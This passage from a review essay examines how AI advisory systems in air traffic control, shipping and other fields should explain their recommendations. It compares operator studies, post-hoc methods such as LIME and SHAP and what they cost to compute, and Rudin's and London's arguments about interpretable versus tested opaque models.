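Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight controllers, who gave both sides some support, though the group was small and they were imagining the tool. Besides explanations for reports, six wanted to know why the AI had treated two similar-looking conflicts differently, and six wanted explanations to help them learn from it. Two controllers said both of these kinds of explanation mattered more after the work than during it. One of the two said that live traffic leaves "no room for creativity", because colleagues have to be able to predict what a controller will do.

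Another controller thought an explanation could completely change their decision, particularly if the AI had detected something they had missed. For live work, the controllers proposed short messages they could switch on and off, or a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant traffic on the radar. They wanted more detail later, alongside a replay of the radar picture. All eight also described explanations as very important in their training, where an instructor can pause a simulator to explain.

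In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) gave controllers something more concrete to criticise, a prototype called CODA. It can take over routine tasks such as changing an aircraft's transponder code, the number that identifies it on radar, but it is not allowed to keep aircraft apart or resolve conflicts. In manual mode, CODA only monitors and informs. In a second mode, it suggests taking a task and waits for approval. In a third, it takes the task itself, notifies the controller and gives them a short time to veto this.

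Eight instructors, each with more than 15 years' experience, and some students reviewed the design in three workshops in Toulouse. The first version allowed five seconds for a veto. The controllers called that much too short and asked for 10 seconds, or preferably 15. They also wanted to be able to take back a task at any point before CODA started it. They asked for five or six minutes' notice of mode changes because they plan that far ahead, and one remark in the notes was that three minutes "becomes uncomfortable".

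They also rejected fixed lists of safe and unsafe tasks. A speed change that smooths the flow of traffic might be suitable for CODA, but the same change made to keep two aircraft apart is not. The controller may even be holding back a routine instruction on purpose, as part of a plan the software has no information about.

CODA's explanations are narrow. When it proposes or takes a task, it shows what changed, which flight or task is affected, why now, what will happen next, and what the controller can do about it. The reason might be that predicted traffic and task load are both high. It comes directly from the rule that triggered the change, so nobody has to infer it afterwards. Further detail appears only on request. CODA can also use body sensors to estimate how tired or overloaded the controller is. The controllers wanted to see the word "fatigue" if it mattered and otherwise to be left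 alone.

The workshops were small, with only two controllers at each of the last two. Veyrié and colleagues present the results as design requirements and do not claim that the interface improves performance. One controller said, "You don't want to lose time by checking," a concern relevant to every display in this field.

A project for the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain went further and set a target reading time for each layer of information. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, describe an assistant that recommends the order in which aircraft should use the single runway. An overview of traffic should take under five seconds to read, a change of order and its main reason under ten seconds, and the data behind the change under a minute. A log of all the changes, intended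 for after the shift, should take one to five minutes. These are design targets, not measured reading times, and the team adapted them from an earlier scheme for military displays.

The team tried several ways to explain why an aircraft has its place in the order and settled on the simplest, which tells the controller when the aircraft should use the runway. The team calls this an explanation, but it is a forecast of what will happen next, and it leaves the controller to work out why.

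Luckcuck and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the nuclear sector. They had earlier presented scenarios to 16 stakeholders in the sector and asked what they would want to know. They argue that a system should give less detail in an emergency, and that even on a normal day, an explanation should not overload operators and delay their decisions at a critical moment.

### Explaining a ship's manoeuvre before it happens

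If explanations take time to read, a system could prepare them early. Jose, Madsen and colleagues built such a system for officers who supervise automated collision avoidance at sea (*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, 2026). The officer must approve each proposed manoeuvre or take control.

The underlying planner considers many possible paths, each with a different change of speed or course. It gives every path a cost, φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ), where S is the traffic situation, τ is the path, and each f is one of seven separate costs. These cover collision risk, compliance with the international rules for preventing collisions, departures from the planned speed and course, and abrupt changes. The planner picks the path with the lowest total and repeats the calculation every five seconds. The explanation then takes five steps:

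1. The system simulates its own ship and the others five seconds ahead, runs the planner on the result, and repeats this until its predictions become unreliable.
2. It stops at the first moment when the planner would depart from the planned speed or course. That is the coming manoeuvre.
3. It selects two paths for comparison. One is the original route, and the other is the cheapest path of a kind the officer might have expected, such as a turn to port (left).
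4. It compares the costs one by one and keeps the one on which the proposed path beats the alternative by most.
5. It turns that cost into something a navigator would recognise, such as the closest distance to another ship or the number of a collision rule, and puts it in a short sentence beside the map.

Suppose another ship is approaching head-on and the planner proposes a turn to starboard (right). With invented costs, and leaving out those that are equal, the comparison with a port turn might be:

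| Cost | Starboard turn (proposed) | Port turn (alternative) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Breaking the collision rules | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Leaving the planned course | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Total | 6 | 16 | −10 |

The rules account for the largest difference, so the officer would read that a port turn breaks the rule for head-on encounters. The message is quick to read because it omits the slightly higher collision risk and the one respect in which the port turn is better. What it reports is true of the system because the figure comes from the planner's own calculation. This is possible because engineers built the planner from separate costs that people can name, whereas a neural network has no such list. The forecast can still be wrong. In the tests, the other ships held straight courses and the system knew their positions perfectly, but at sea a ship might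 turn and make the prepared explanation irrelevant.

Four experienced officers tried it on videos of four encounters. They generally rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to accept or refuse a manoeuvre. Their answers also suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer ignored the explanation in the first encounter because the path on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved.

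The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in one encounter with two oncoming ships, where the officers wanted to agree with the other crews on a manoeuvre that would break a collision rule. The contrast correctly showed why the planner avoided that option, but the officers disagreed because they, unlike the planner, could arrange it by radio.

None of this shows that the explanations improved decisions, because every trial included them and no officers saw only the map for comparison. Participants could also pause and rewind the video. Jose and colleagues warn that the officers may have liked the explanations partly because they were new. They suggest supplying explanations on request or only in complicated encounters.

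### What to show before, during and after the decision

EASA leaves the applicant to define when each explanation should appear. The table below combines this section's proposals into one possible schedule of explanations for the controller's advisory. Most of the timings come from operators' requests or designers' targets, and experiments have tested only parts of the schedule.

| When | What to show | Example | Where the idea comes from |
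|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift, in training and briefings | How the system usually behaves, where it fails, and what the latest update changed | "The system does not know about temporary airspace closures" | Miller; Luckcuck and colleagues |
| Two to six minutes before the decision, if the system can predict that far | The coming action, its expected result, and one contrast with the likely alternative | "A turn alone leaves four miles. With the altitude change, seven" | Fennedy and colleagues; Veyrié and colleagues; Jose and colleagues |
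| During the decision, in under ten seconds of reading | The proposed action, the forecast and its uncertainty, any warning about the system's limits, and a way to refuse | Both projected tracks, "seven miles, give or take one", and a reject button | Mercado and colleagues; Venditti and colleagues |
| After the decision, in minutes or hours | The factors and alternatives the system considered, with a replay of the traffic | A radar replay that shows why the system treated two similar conflicts differently | Miller; Fennedy and colleagues; Venditti and colleagues |

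## The view that explanations can be computed after the fact

Unlike the ship planner, a deep neural network has no list of named costs to report. Developers of post-hoc methods argue that nobody needs to rebuild the network, because a second program can work out which inputs mattered to the network's output.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argued for keeping the explanation separate from the model. They thought a model simple enough for people to understand could not be accurate at tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. With a separate explainer, engineers can use whichever model performs best without changing it.

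The separation also suits organisations that buy their AI. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, points out that such methods need only a model's inputs and outputs. An air traffic service may never see the code of a conflict detector it has bought, but it can often run the detector on inputs it chooses. If the supplier later replaces the model, the controllers' explanation display can stay the same. These methods can also give different people different amounts of detail. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050.

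Defenders add that explanations give people something to inspect when they would otherwise have nothing. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a program that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of its test cases right. The explanations showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test score did not reveal this problem. However, such discoveries help developers who have time to look, rather than operators in the middle of a shift.

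### LIME

LIME, the method that exposed the fault, builds a small model that imitates the large one near a single case. Suppose an alarm watches two aircraft. It outputs 1 only if closing speed is high (x₁ = 1) and separation is falling (x₂ = 1), so f = x₁·x₂. The alarm has just sounded, and LIME explains it as follows:

1. It makes altered copies of the case by switching inputs off. With two inputs, the possible versions are (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0).
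2. It runs the alarm on each version. The output is 1 for the first and 0 for the other three.
3. It weights each version by its closeness to the real case, say 1 for the original, ½ for one change and ¼ for two.
4. It fits a small linear model, g = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, by choosing the w's that make the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ weight × (f − g)², as small as possible.
5. It reports w₁ and w₂ as the importance of the two inputs. With hundreds of inputs, it would keep only a few.

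Here w₁ and w₂ are both 0.67, so the two conditions get equal credit. The small model's output for the real case is 0.89, not 1, because no linear formula can reproduce an alarm that needs both conditions. If all four versions had equal weight, w₁ and w₂ would both be 0.5 and the small model's output would be 0.75. The explanation therefore depends on how the designer chooses to weight the versions.

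"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, acknowledges that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the original model behaves irregularly even close to the case being explained. But LIME can measure how well the linear model fits the original there, and the paper suggests showing this measurement to the user.

### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods belong to one family. Each method gives every input a number, and the numbers add up to approximately the model's output. Lundberg and Lee proposed choosing the numbers with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, and called their version SHAP.

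The inputs are the players. A coalition S is a set of inputs that keep their real values while all the others take a baseline value, and v(S) is the model's output in that condition. With M inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i if the inputs arrive one at a time in random order. The second is the change in output when i joins S. So φᵢ is the average change in output when i arrives.

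With a baseline of (0,0), the alarm has four coalition values:

| Inputs that keep their real values | What the alarm receives | v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0,0) | 0 |
| Closing speed only | (1,0) | 0 |
| Separation only | (0,1) | 0 |
| Both | (1,1) | 1 |

Closing speed adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. Each order has a weight of ½, so φ₁ = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5. By symmetry, φ₂ is also 0.5, and the two add up to the alarm's output of 1.

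Lundberg and Lee proved that, within this family, only Shapley values have three properties. The numbers add up exactly to the output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME's numbers lack the first property because they add up to 0.89, which is not the model's output.

The proof determines the formula but not the baseline. Suppose the baseline is (0,1), two aircraft drawing together slowly. Closing speed then gets 1 and separation gets 0, although the alarm and the traffic are the same. The baseline is one way to represent an absent input, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) lists others, such as drawing values at random from past data. Some of these ignore the links between inputs. The calculation uses the alarm's output for a high closing speed with steady separation, a combination that hardly makes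 sense in real traffic.

The two numbers don't show how the conditions combine. With the baseline back at (0,0), each condition would also get 0.5 if the alarm sounded when *either* one held. A controller would want to know which kind of alarm it was, because correcting one condition silences an alarm that requires both but not an alarm that requires only one.

### Gradients and saliency maps

If engineers can see inside a neural network, they can get an attribution with far fewer runs. They run the network once on the real input, then work backwards through its layers to calculate how much the output would change if each part of the input changed very slightly. That rate of change is the gradient. For an image, the program colours each pixel by the size of its gradient to produce a saliency map. On a chest X-ray, the bright areas are where a small change would most affect the diagnosis.

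A gradient measures only how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. An alarm that jumps from 0 to 1 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so these methods need a smooth score, such as a probability. A smooth score can still level off near its maximum, where the gradient may be almost zero even for an input that pushed the score that high.

Integrated Gradients deals with this by moving from a baseline to the real input in small steps. It averages each input's gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the input's total change. If x₁·x₂ is a smooth score, the gradient for each input rises steadily from 0 at (0,0) to 1 at (1,1). The average is 0.5, so each input gets 0.5, as with Shapley values.

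These methods need the network's internal weights, which a supplier may not provide, and they only work on models that have gradients. If a model has no gradients, engineers can train a second network to imitate it and use that network's gradients, but the explanation then describes the second network.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the situation that would have changed the output. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of the UK's Project Bluebird, gives an example of what a controller might read. The agent advises a left turn for aircraft A because aircraft B is approaching on the right. It would have advised no turn if B had been five nautical miles further away. The study describes a hypothetical future trial in London airspace and leaves the choice of explanation method open, even though the agent has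 only about 8,320 parameters.

To find a counterfactual, a program starts with a different output from the one the model gave, here "no turn". It then varies the inputs and reruns the model to find the smallest change that produces that output. Designers have to define "smallest", because the data don't determine whether five miles of distance is a bigger change than 1,000 feet of altitude. They also need to exclude changes that could not happen, such as an airliner stopping in mid-air.

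Counterfactuals can distinguish the two alarms that Shapley values could not. Changing either condition silences the alarm that needs both, while both must change to silence the alarm that needs only one. Anyone can also check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered input. If the recommendation disappears, the counterfactual is true of the model. But it is true only of that alteration, and the controller still doesn't know what the agent would do if B were five miles further away and also climbing.

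### Why exact Shapley values take so long

Each input is either in a coalition or out of it, so M inputs make 2^M coalitions. The alarm has four coalitions. A model with 20 inputs has about a million, which would take 17 minutes at one millisecond per run. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of software that detects attacks on networked devices, uses models with 39 inputs. Those make about 550 billion coalitions, which would take 17 years at the same speed.

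Sampling is the most general remedy. A program can draw random orders of arrival and average what each input adds. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP instead draws random coalitions and fits a linear model to them, as LIME does, but with weights chosen to yield Shapley values. Using fewer samples saves time but increases the error. In tests on text classifiers, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) found that the largest error in a typical KernelSHAP explanation was 10–43% of the largest attribution, depending on the collection of texts. For plain sampling it was 16–84%. Errors that large could easily make the second most important factor appear first. Two explanations of the same case can also differ, because each uses new random samples.

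Models made of decision trees allow an exact shortcut. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the inputs and ends at a "leaf" that holds a prediction. The algorithm in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), known as TreeSHAP, goes down each tree once and tracks what share of all coalitions would reach each leaf, so it never has to list the coalitions. Its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the most leaves on any tree and D the depth. For 1,000 trees with 16 leaves and a depth of four, this product is 256,000, however many inputs there are. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced the D² to D.

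Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, estimated that sampling would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain one set of kidney-disease predictions with little random error. TreeSHAP has no sampling error, but its two versions represent absent inputs differently, so each is exact only for its own definition of absence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two versions disagree whenever inputs are correlated.

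For other models, engineers can train a second network to predict the Shapley values in a single run. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains this network without first calculating any true Shapley values. During training, the program draws random coalitions of features and penalises the network when its predicted values for a coalition don't add up to the change in the model's output. Explaining 1,000 small images took 0.04 minutes, against 454 minutes for KernelSHAP. Training took 694 minutes, so FastSHAP would take less time overall after about 1,500 images.

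The accuracy of trained explainers varies. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains models that read heart traces, took a calculation that needed 17.9 seconds per heartbeat and made it about 1,000 times faster, while staying nearly as faithful on real heart data. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that a trained explainer's scores had a correlation of 0.61 with reference values that take longer to compute on restaurant and business reviews, but only 0.42 on a test of logical relations between sentences, where data was limited. A trained explainer is also another network that can fail on unusual cases, which are the ones an operator most needs explained, and it may need retraining whenever the supplier updates the model.

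### How long explanations take in practice

According to *XAI-on-RAN* (2025), which concerns mobile networks, a method that runs the model m times, one run after another, has a delay of m times the length of a run. Two studies from late 2026 show how much this matters. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) timed explanations of a small network that detects faults in datacentres. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) timed several of the same methods on a predictor that relies on a large pretrained network. The table also includes the image results from Jethani and colleagues and a comparison from mobile-network control in *SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026).

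| Model explained | LIME | SHAP by sampling, unless noted | Integrated Gradients | Faster alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datacentre fault detector (Rajkumar and colleagues) | 283 ms | 31 ms | 13 ms | None tested |
| Predictor built on a large network (Eisenberg and colleagues) | 14.6 s | 53.7 s | 27 ms, after 105 s of set-up | FastSHAP, 27 ms, after 58 s of set-up |
| Image classifier (Jethani and colleagues) | Not tested | 27 s | 55 ms | FastSHAP, 2.4 ms, after 11.6 hours of training |
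| Video-streaming controller (Jabbari and colleagues) | 159 ms | 141 ms (type of SHAP not specified) | Not tested | SIA, 0.65 ms |

KernelSHAP took over 1,700 times as long in the second study as in the first, so a method's delay can't be predicted well from its name. The rule accounts for the slow results quite well. Eisenberg and colleagues used 500 altered copies for LIME. For KernelSHAP they used 64 coalitions with 32 background cases each, or 2,048 runs. At about 27 ms per run, LIME would take roughly 14 seconds and KernelSHAP roughly 55. Eisenberg and colleagues were promoting a rival, interpretable model, but the arithmetic would be the same for anyone who used those settings.

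A controller with under a minute to decide could hardly use an explanation that takes 54 seconds to compute. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing healthcare AI, describes even two seconds as too slow for a dashboard that keeps refreshing. At 31 or 141 ms, though, the computing time is negligible compared with the time the operator needs to read the explanation.

Waiting longer doesn't guarantee a better explanation either. Rajkumar and colleagues hid the inputs that each method ranked highest and measured how much this reduced the change in the fault score. Integrated Gradients took 13 ms and did better than a more elaborate method that took 59 ms. The test covered only 50 cases from one artificial data stream.

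The paper's contribution was to reuse old explanations. In a short trial, the program computed a new explanation for 17 of 101 readings and otherwise showed the last one, labelled as old. This cut the average delay from 63 to 10 ms. In a longer run, the first new explanation appeared on average 34 seconds after a temperature fault began. Readings arrived only every ten seconds and the detector needed several to flag a fault, so the milliseconds saved made little difference to how soon an engineer could see an explanation.

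### SIA's shortcut

SIA explains AI agents that control mobile networks, for instance by choosing the picture quality of a video stream. It is quick because it never reruns the agent. It keeps a running count of what the agent did in the past and explains each new decision in four steps:

1. It gives each indicator, such as download speed, a label for its recent change, its level and its forecast, for example "rising, high, expected to drop".
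2. It looks up how often the agent took each action when that indicator had that label.
3. It averages these frequencies across all the indicators.
4. It scores each indicator by how far its own frequencies depart from the average, and lowers the score if the agent's choice differs from the usual one for that label.

The formula is ISₖ = D(Pₖ ‖ P̄) × δ. Here Pₖ is the set of action frequencies for indicator k, P̄ is the average across indicators, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and δ is the adjustment in step 4. Suppose the agent lowered the picture quality in 90% of past cases with the current speed label, but in only 50% of cases with the current label of each of two other indicators. The average is 63%. Before the adjustment, speed scores 0.19 and the others 0.04 each, so SIA would identify speed as the main influence.

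This describes the agent's usual behavior, not the calculation it has just made. If the agent lowered the quality for a new reason, the counts would still indicate the old one. SIA also scores each indicator separately, so it would miss a rule like the alarm's, which depends on two conditions together. Jabbari and colleagues add that explanations are poor at first, while the counts are sparse, and get worse when forecasts are badly wrong.

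SIA did help engineers improve a streaming agent. It showed that the agent had forecasts for one measure of network speed but only past values for a closely related one, and had therefore learned to look at the wrong moments. After a redesign, the agent delivered 9% more video data per second than a version without forecasts, compared with 1.8% more before the redesign. But this was design work, and the study did not test whether the explanations would help a person watching the network make better decisions.

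The researchers emphasise that SIA is over 200 times faster than SHAP and LIME. *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, discussing a similar ratio, warns that such figures are informative only alongside the absolute times. 141 ms is already fast for a person. The speedup matters more when software uses the explanation, as in SIA's optional module for overriding the agent's choices. *XAI-on-RAN* puts some control loops in mobile networks at 10 to 100 ms, which is too short for a person to read an explanation.

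### What a careful defender claims

"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, says that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. LIME aims instead for an explanation that matches the model's behaviour near the case in question. "Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning", by the same researchers that year, acknowledges that some fields may need exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and that a black box may be unacceptable there.

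*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares post-hoc explanations to scientific models, which also leave things out. Physicists learn from frictionless planes because they know where the simplification fails. On this view, a post-hoc explanation can be useful if people know its limits and someone has validated it. This standard is hard to meet, because a controller given a one-line reason usually doesn't know what it leaves out.

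*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that post-hoc explanations can help people understand a model's behaviour and how it might have reached an output, but only under certain conditions. It does not defend the stronger claim that these explanations reveal how the model actually reached the output.

A careful defender of after-the-fact explanations names a task and shows that the explanation helps with it. Lundberg and colleagues did this for a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. They trained it on one year of records and treated the next three years as live use. As a test, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but a chart of how much each input contributed to the error showed when it began. The same kind of chart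 revealed a real fault in the hospital's records that nobody had noticed. The method requires the actual length of each procedure, so it can help the people who maintain the model but can't guide a decision while the procedure is under way.

Validation also has to match the task. *RISED* checks how often the most important factor for a patient is among the three most important factors overall, and states that this measures consistency, not faithfulness. An explanation for a patient with a rare condition might fail this check because it is correct. For the controller's advisory, a developer might claim only that the display highlights the aircraft that affected the recommendation. The developer could test this on recorded traffic by removing each highlighted aircraft and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Passing this test would justify the highlighting, but not an on-screen statement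 of why the system made the recommendation.

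## The view that readable models or tested performance should replace such explanations

Instead of testing explanations, a developer could build a conflict detector that controllers can read, or test an unreadable one so thoroughly that nobody needs its reasons. Advocates of either approach reject post-hoc explanations as a safeguard, but they disagree about whether operators should ever use a model that nobody can understand.

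### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people making such decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Rudin treats an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates most of the original model's behaviour. If it matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original, so a simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the operator doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Rudin concludes that the operator can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

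This logic holds for an explanation that stands in for the whole model, but not for one that covers only part of it. For example, Project Bluebird's counterfactual about the distance of aircraft B can be exactly true of the agent while leaving out almost everything else about it.

Incomplete explanations are also a problem. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a husky, for which the saliency map for the label "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Each map showed which part of the picture mattered but not how the network used it.

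An explanation can also match a model's outputs but be wrong about how the model produced them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Because both are correlated with race, a second model built on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. If the second model were used to explain the first, it would falsely indicate that the first predicted someone's arrest because they were black.

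Rudin's argument is weakest where it moves from "sometimes wrong" to "untrustworthy". Operators may have some idea of where the errors are, since LIME, for example, can measure how well its simple model fits near the case in question. An imperfect explanation can also be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximations can improve clinicians' grasp of how a system behaves and make clinicians and AI more accurate together. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, accepts that explanations often give up completeness, and even realism, to be understandable, and thinks this is broadly right. Rudin's argument can't settle whether such explanations help, which has to be tested by experiment.

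Rudin also prefers readable models for reasons closer to an operator's concerns. People often have relevant information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't realise this. With a readable model, they would see the omission and could allow for it.

Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). If the form needed only five pieces of information, about 5% would.

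### A seizure score that a doctor can add up

Doctors have long used scores that they can add up by hand, and they designed many of them by trial and error. Rudin would leave the design to an algorithm, which looks for the model f with the lowest value of

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (size of f)

The size is the number of rules or scored items, and λ is the penalty for each one. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds an item only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search can be very hard to compute, but it finishes before anyone uses the model.

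A program called RiskSLIM, which uses a smoother measure of error and allows only whole-number points, produced the 2HELPS2B score. The score is for hospital patients whose brain activity doctors are recording with an electroencephalogram (EEG). Some of these patients have seizures with no outward sign, and recording everyone for days is expensive. The doctor adds up the points:

| Finding | Points |
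|---|---|
| A past seizure, or a recent suspected one | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| Certain repeating patterns, on one side of the brain or separately on both | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two cycles a second (one type doesn't count) | 1 |
| Very brief rhythmic bursts that may be part of a seizure | 2 |

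Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, compared the predicted risks with what happened to 2,111 new patients at six hospital centres:

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of a seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Patients who had one | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

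The predictions follow the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − total)). A patient with a past seizure and a one-sided repeating pattern with extra fast activity has a total of 3, so the predicted chance of a seizure is 50%. The doctor can work this out in seconds and can see that the patient's age and medication don't affect the result. Struck and colleagues also used the score to recommend how long to record. If the first hour gives a total of 0, that hour is enough. They recommend 12 hours for a total of 1, and at least 24 hours for a total of 2 or more.

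The score is short partly because a specialist with years of training does the difficult part, recognising the patterns in the traces, before anyone adds up the points. A program that worked from the raw recording would also have to recognise those patterns, and it would be too long to print on a card.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. The claim is strongest for structured data, which means tables whose columns people can understand, such as age or closing speed. One of Rudin's examples uses three rules to predict who will be arrested within two years: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and anyone with more than three past offences. On records from one Florida county, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

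In another project, which aimed to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained far more by reading its models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them.

Rudin also has a theory of why accurate simple models should be common. When data are limited, many different models perform about equally well. If that set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. The argument is more convincing for predicting crime or seizures, where chance plays a large part and many models can tie, than for tasks where the best model hardly ever errs.

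Recent work on tabular data mostly supports Rudin. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model, which give each input its own curve and add up the results, with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited amount.

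*XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. The network matched the opaque models on two datasets and was slightly less accurate than two of them on another. It also beat older interpretable models on nearly every dataset, which suggests that the older designs did lose some accuracy.

Some of these models are only partly readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) adapts a large pretrained network so that each prediction is a weighted average of known cases. Across 55 datasets, one version was right 82.87% of the time, compared with 83.05% for the original network and 83.33% for several runs of it combined. A controller could see which past conflicts counted most towards an alert, but could not follow how the network calculates the similarity between two conflicts from 512 numbers for each.

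The gap between 82.87% and 83.33% is not statistically significant. If it were real, it would mean about one extra error in every 220 cases, which may not matter in an office building but could in a sepsis ward.

Developers can't rely on one readable method being the best for every task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, but did not compare them with opaque models. Two methods did best at predicting quantities, but none was consistently best at sorting cases into classes. The methods that aim for the simplest structure also took much longer to train, which affects the developer and not the operator.

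Evidence for readable models is thinner outside tabular data. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and add up the similarities. Rudin reported that these were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. The comparisons are faithful explanations because the network computes its answer from them, but a person can see that it matched two heads without knowing what the similarity was based on. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) prefers such partly readable networks for medicine and doubts that very simple models are feasible there, because nearly all the recent advances rely on deep learning.

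No readable model does the open-ended language work, such as answering questions and writing reports, that large neural networks do. Readable models are possible for control tasks where engineers can write down what matters. The ship planner, for example, has seven named costs, and CODA has explicit rules. Neither project compared its system with a neural network, so their results don't show how much performance, if any, they gave up for readability.

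Rudin suggests that governments could forbid opaque models in some high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. An air traffic service would then know how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing an interpretable model. At present a buyer often has to rely on the supplier's claims about this, and Rudin notes that suppliers can profit from keeping a model secret.

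### The argument that reliability is enough

If the comparison shows that the opaque conflict detector is better, and trials support it, an argument that the philosopher Alex John London made about medicine in 2019 would favor using it. London argued that doctors already use treatments nobody can explain, as they did with aspirin for most of a century. Theories of why a treatment should work are often wrong, so a good trial is stronger evidence than a plausible theory. Machine learning also finds associations, not causes, so even a correct account of a model may explain little about the patient's disease.

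London concludes that hospitals should judge AI as they judge other medical interventions. As Grote describes the position, the testing should preferably be by randomised trial, and an opaque model that passes is acceptable. Insisting on a less accurate model because it is readable would mean more missed diagnoses.

A well-known model of deaths from pneumonia shows how this view differs from Rudin's. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for others, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where they did well. Supporters of readable models take this as a warning, since a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed people. London replies that the model correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on.

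Maya Krishnan reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Krishnan thinks people have mistaken one possible solution for the problem, and would rather discuss the goals that interpretability is supposed to serve. If an air traffic controller's goal is to keep aircraft apart, the question becomes what would best achieve that, and an explanation is only one option.

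In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma base trust on the process that produces and checks a system's results. Grote lists their four kinds of evidence as validation, tests of robustness, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in the same year that explainable AI offers health care a "false hope". They thought current methods were unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They recommended rigorous testing inside and outside the hospitals where a model originates, and warned against requiring explanations.

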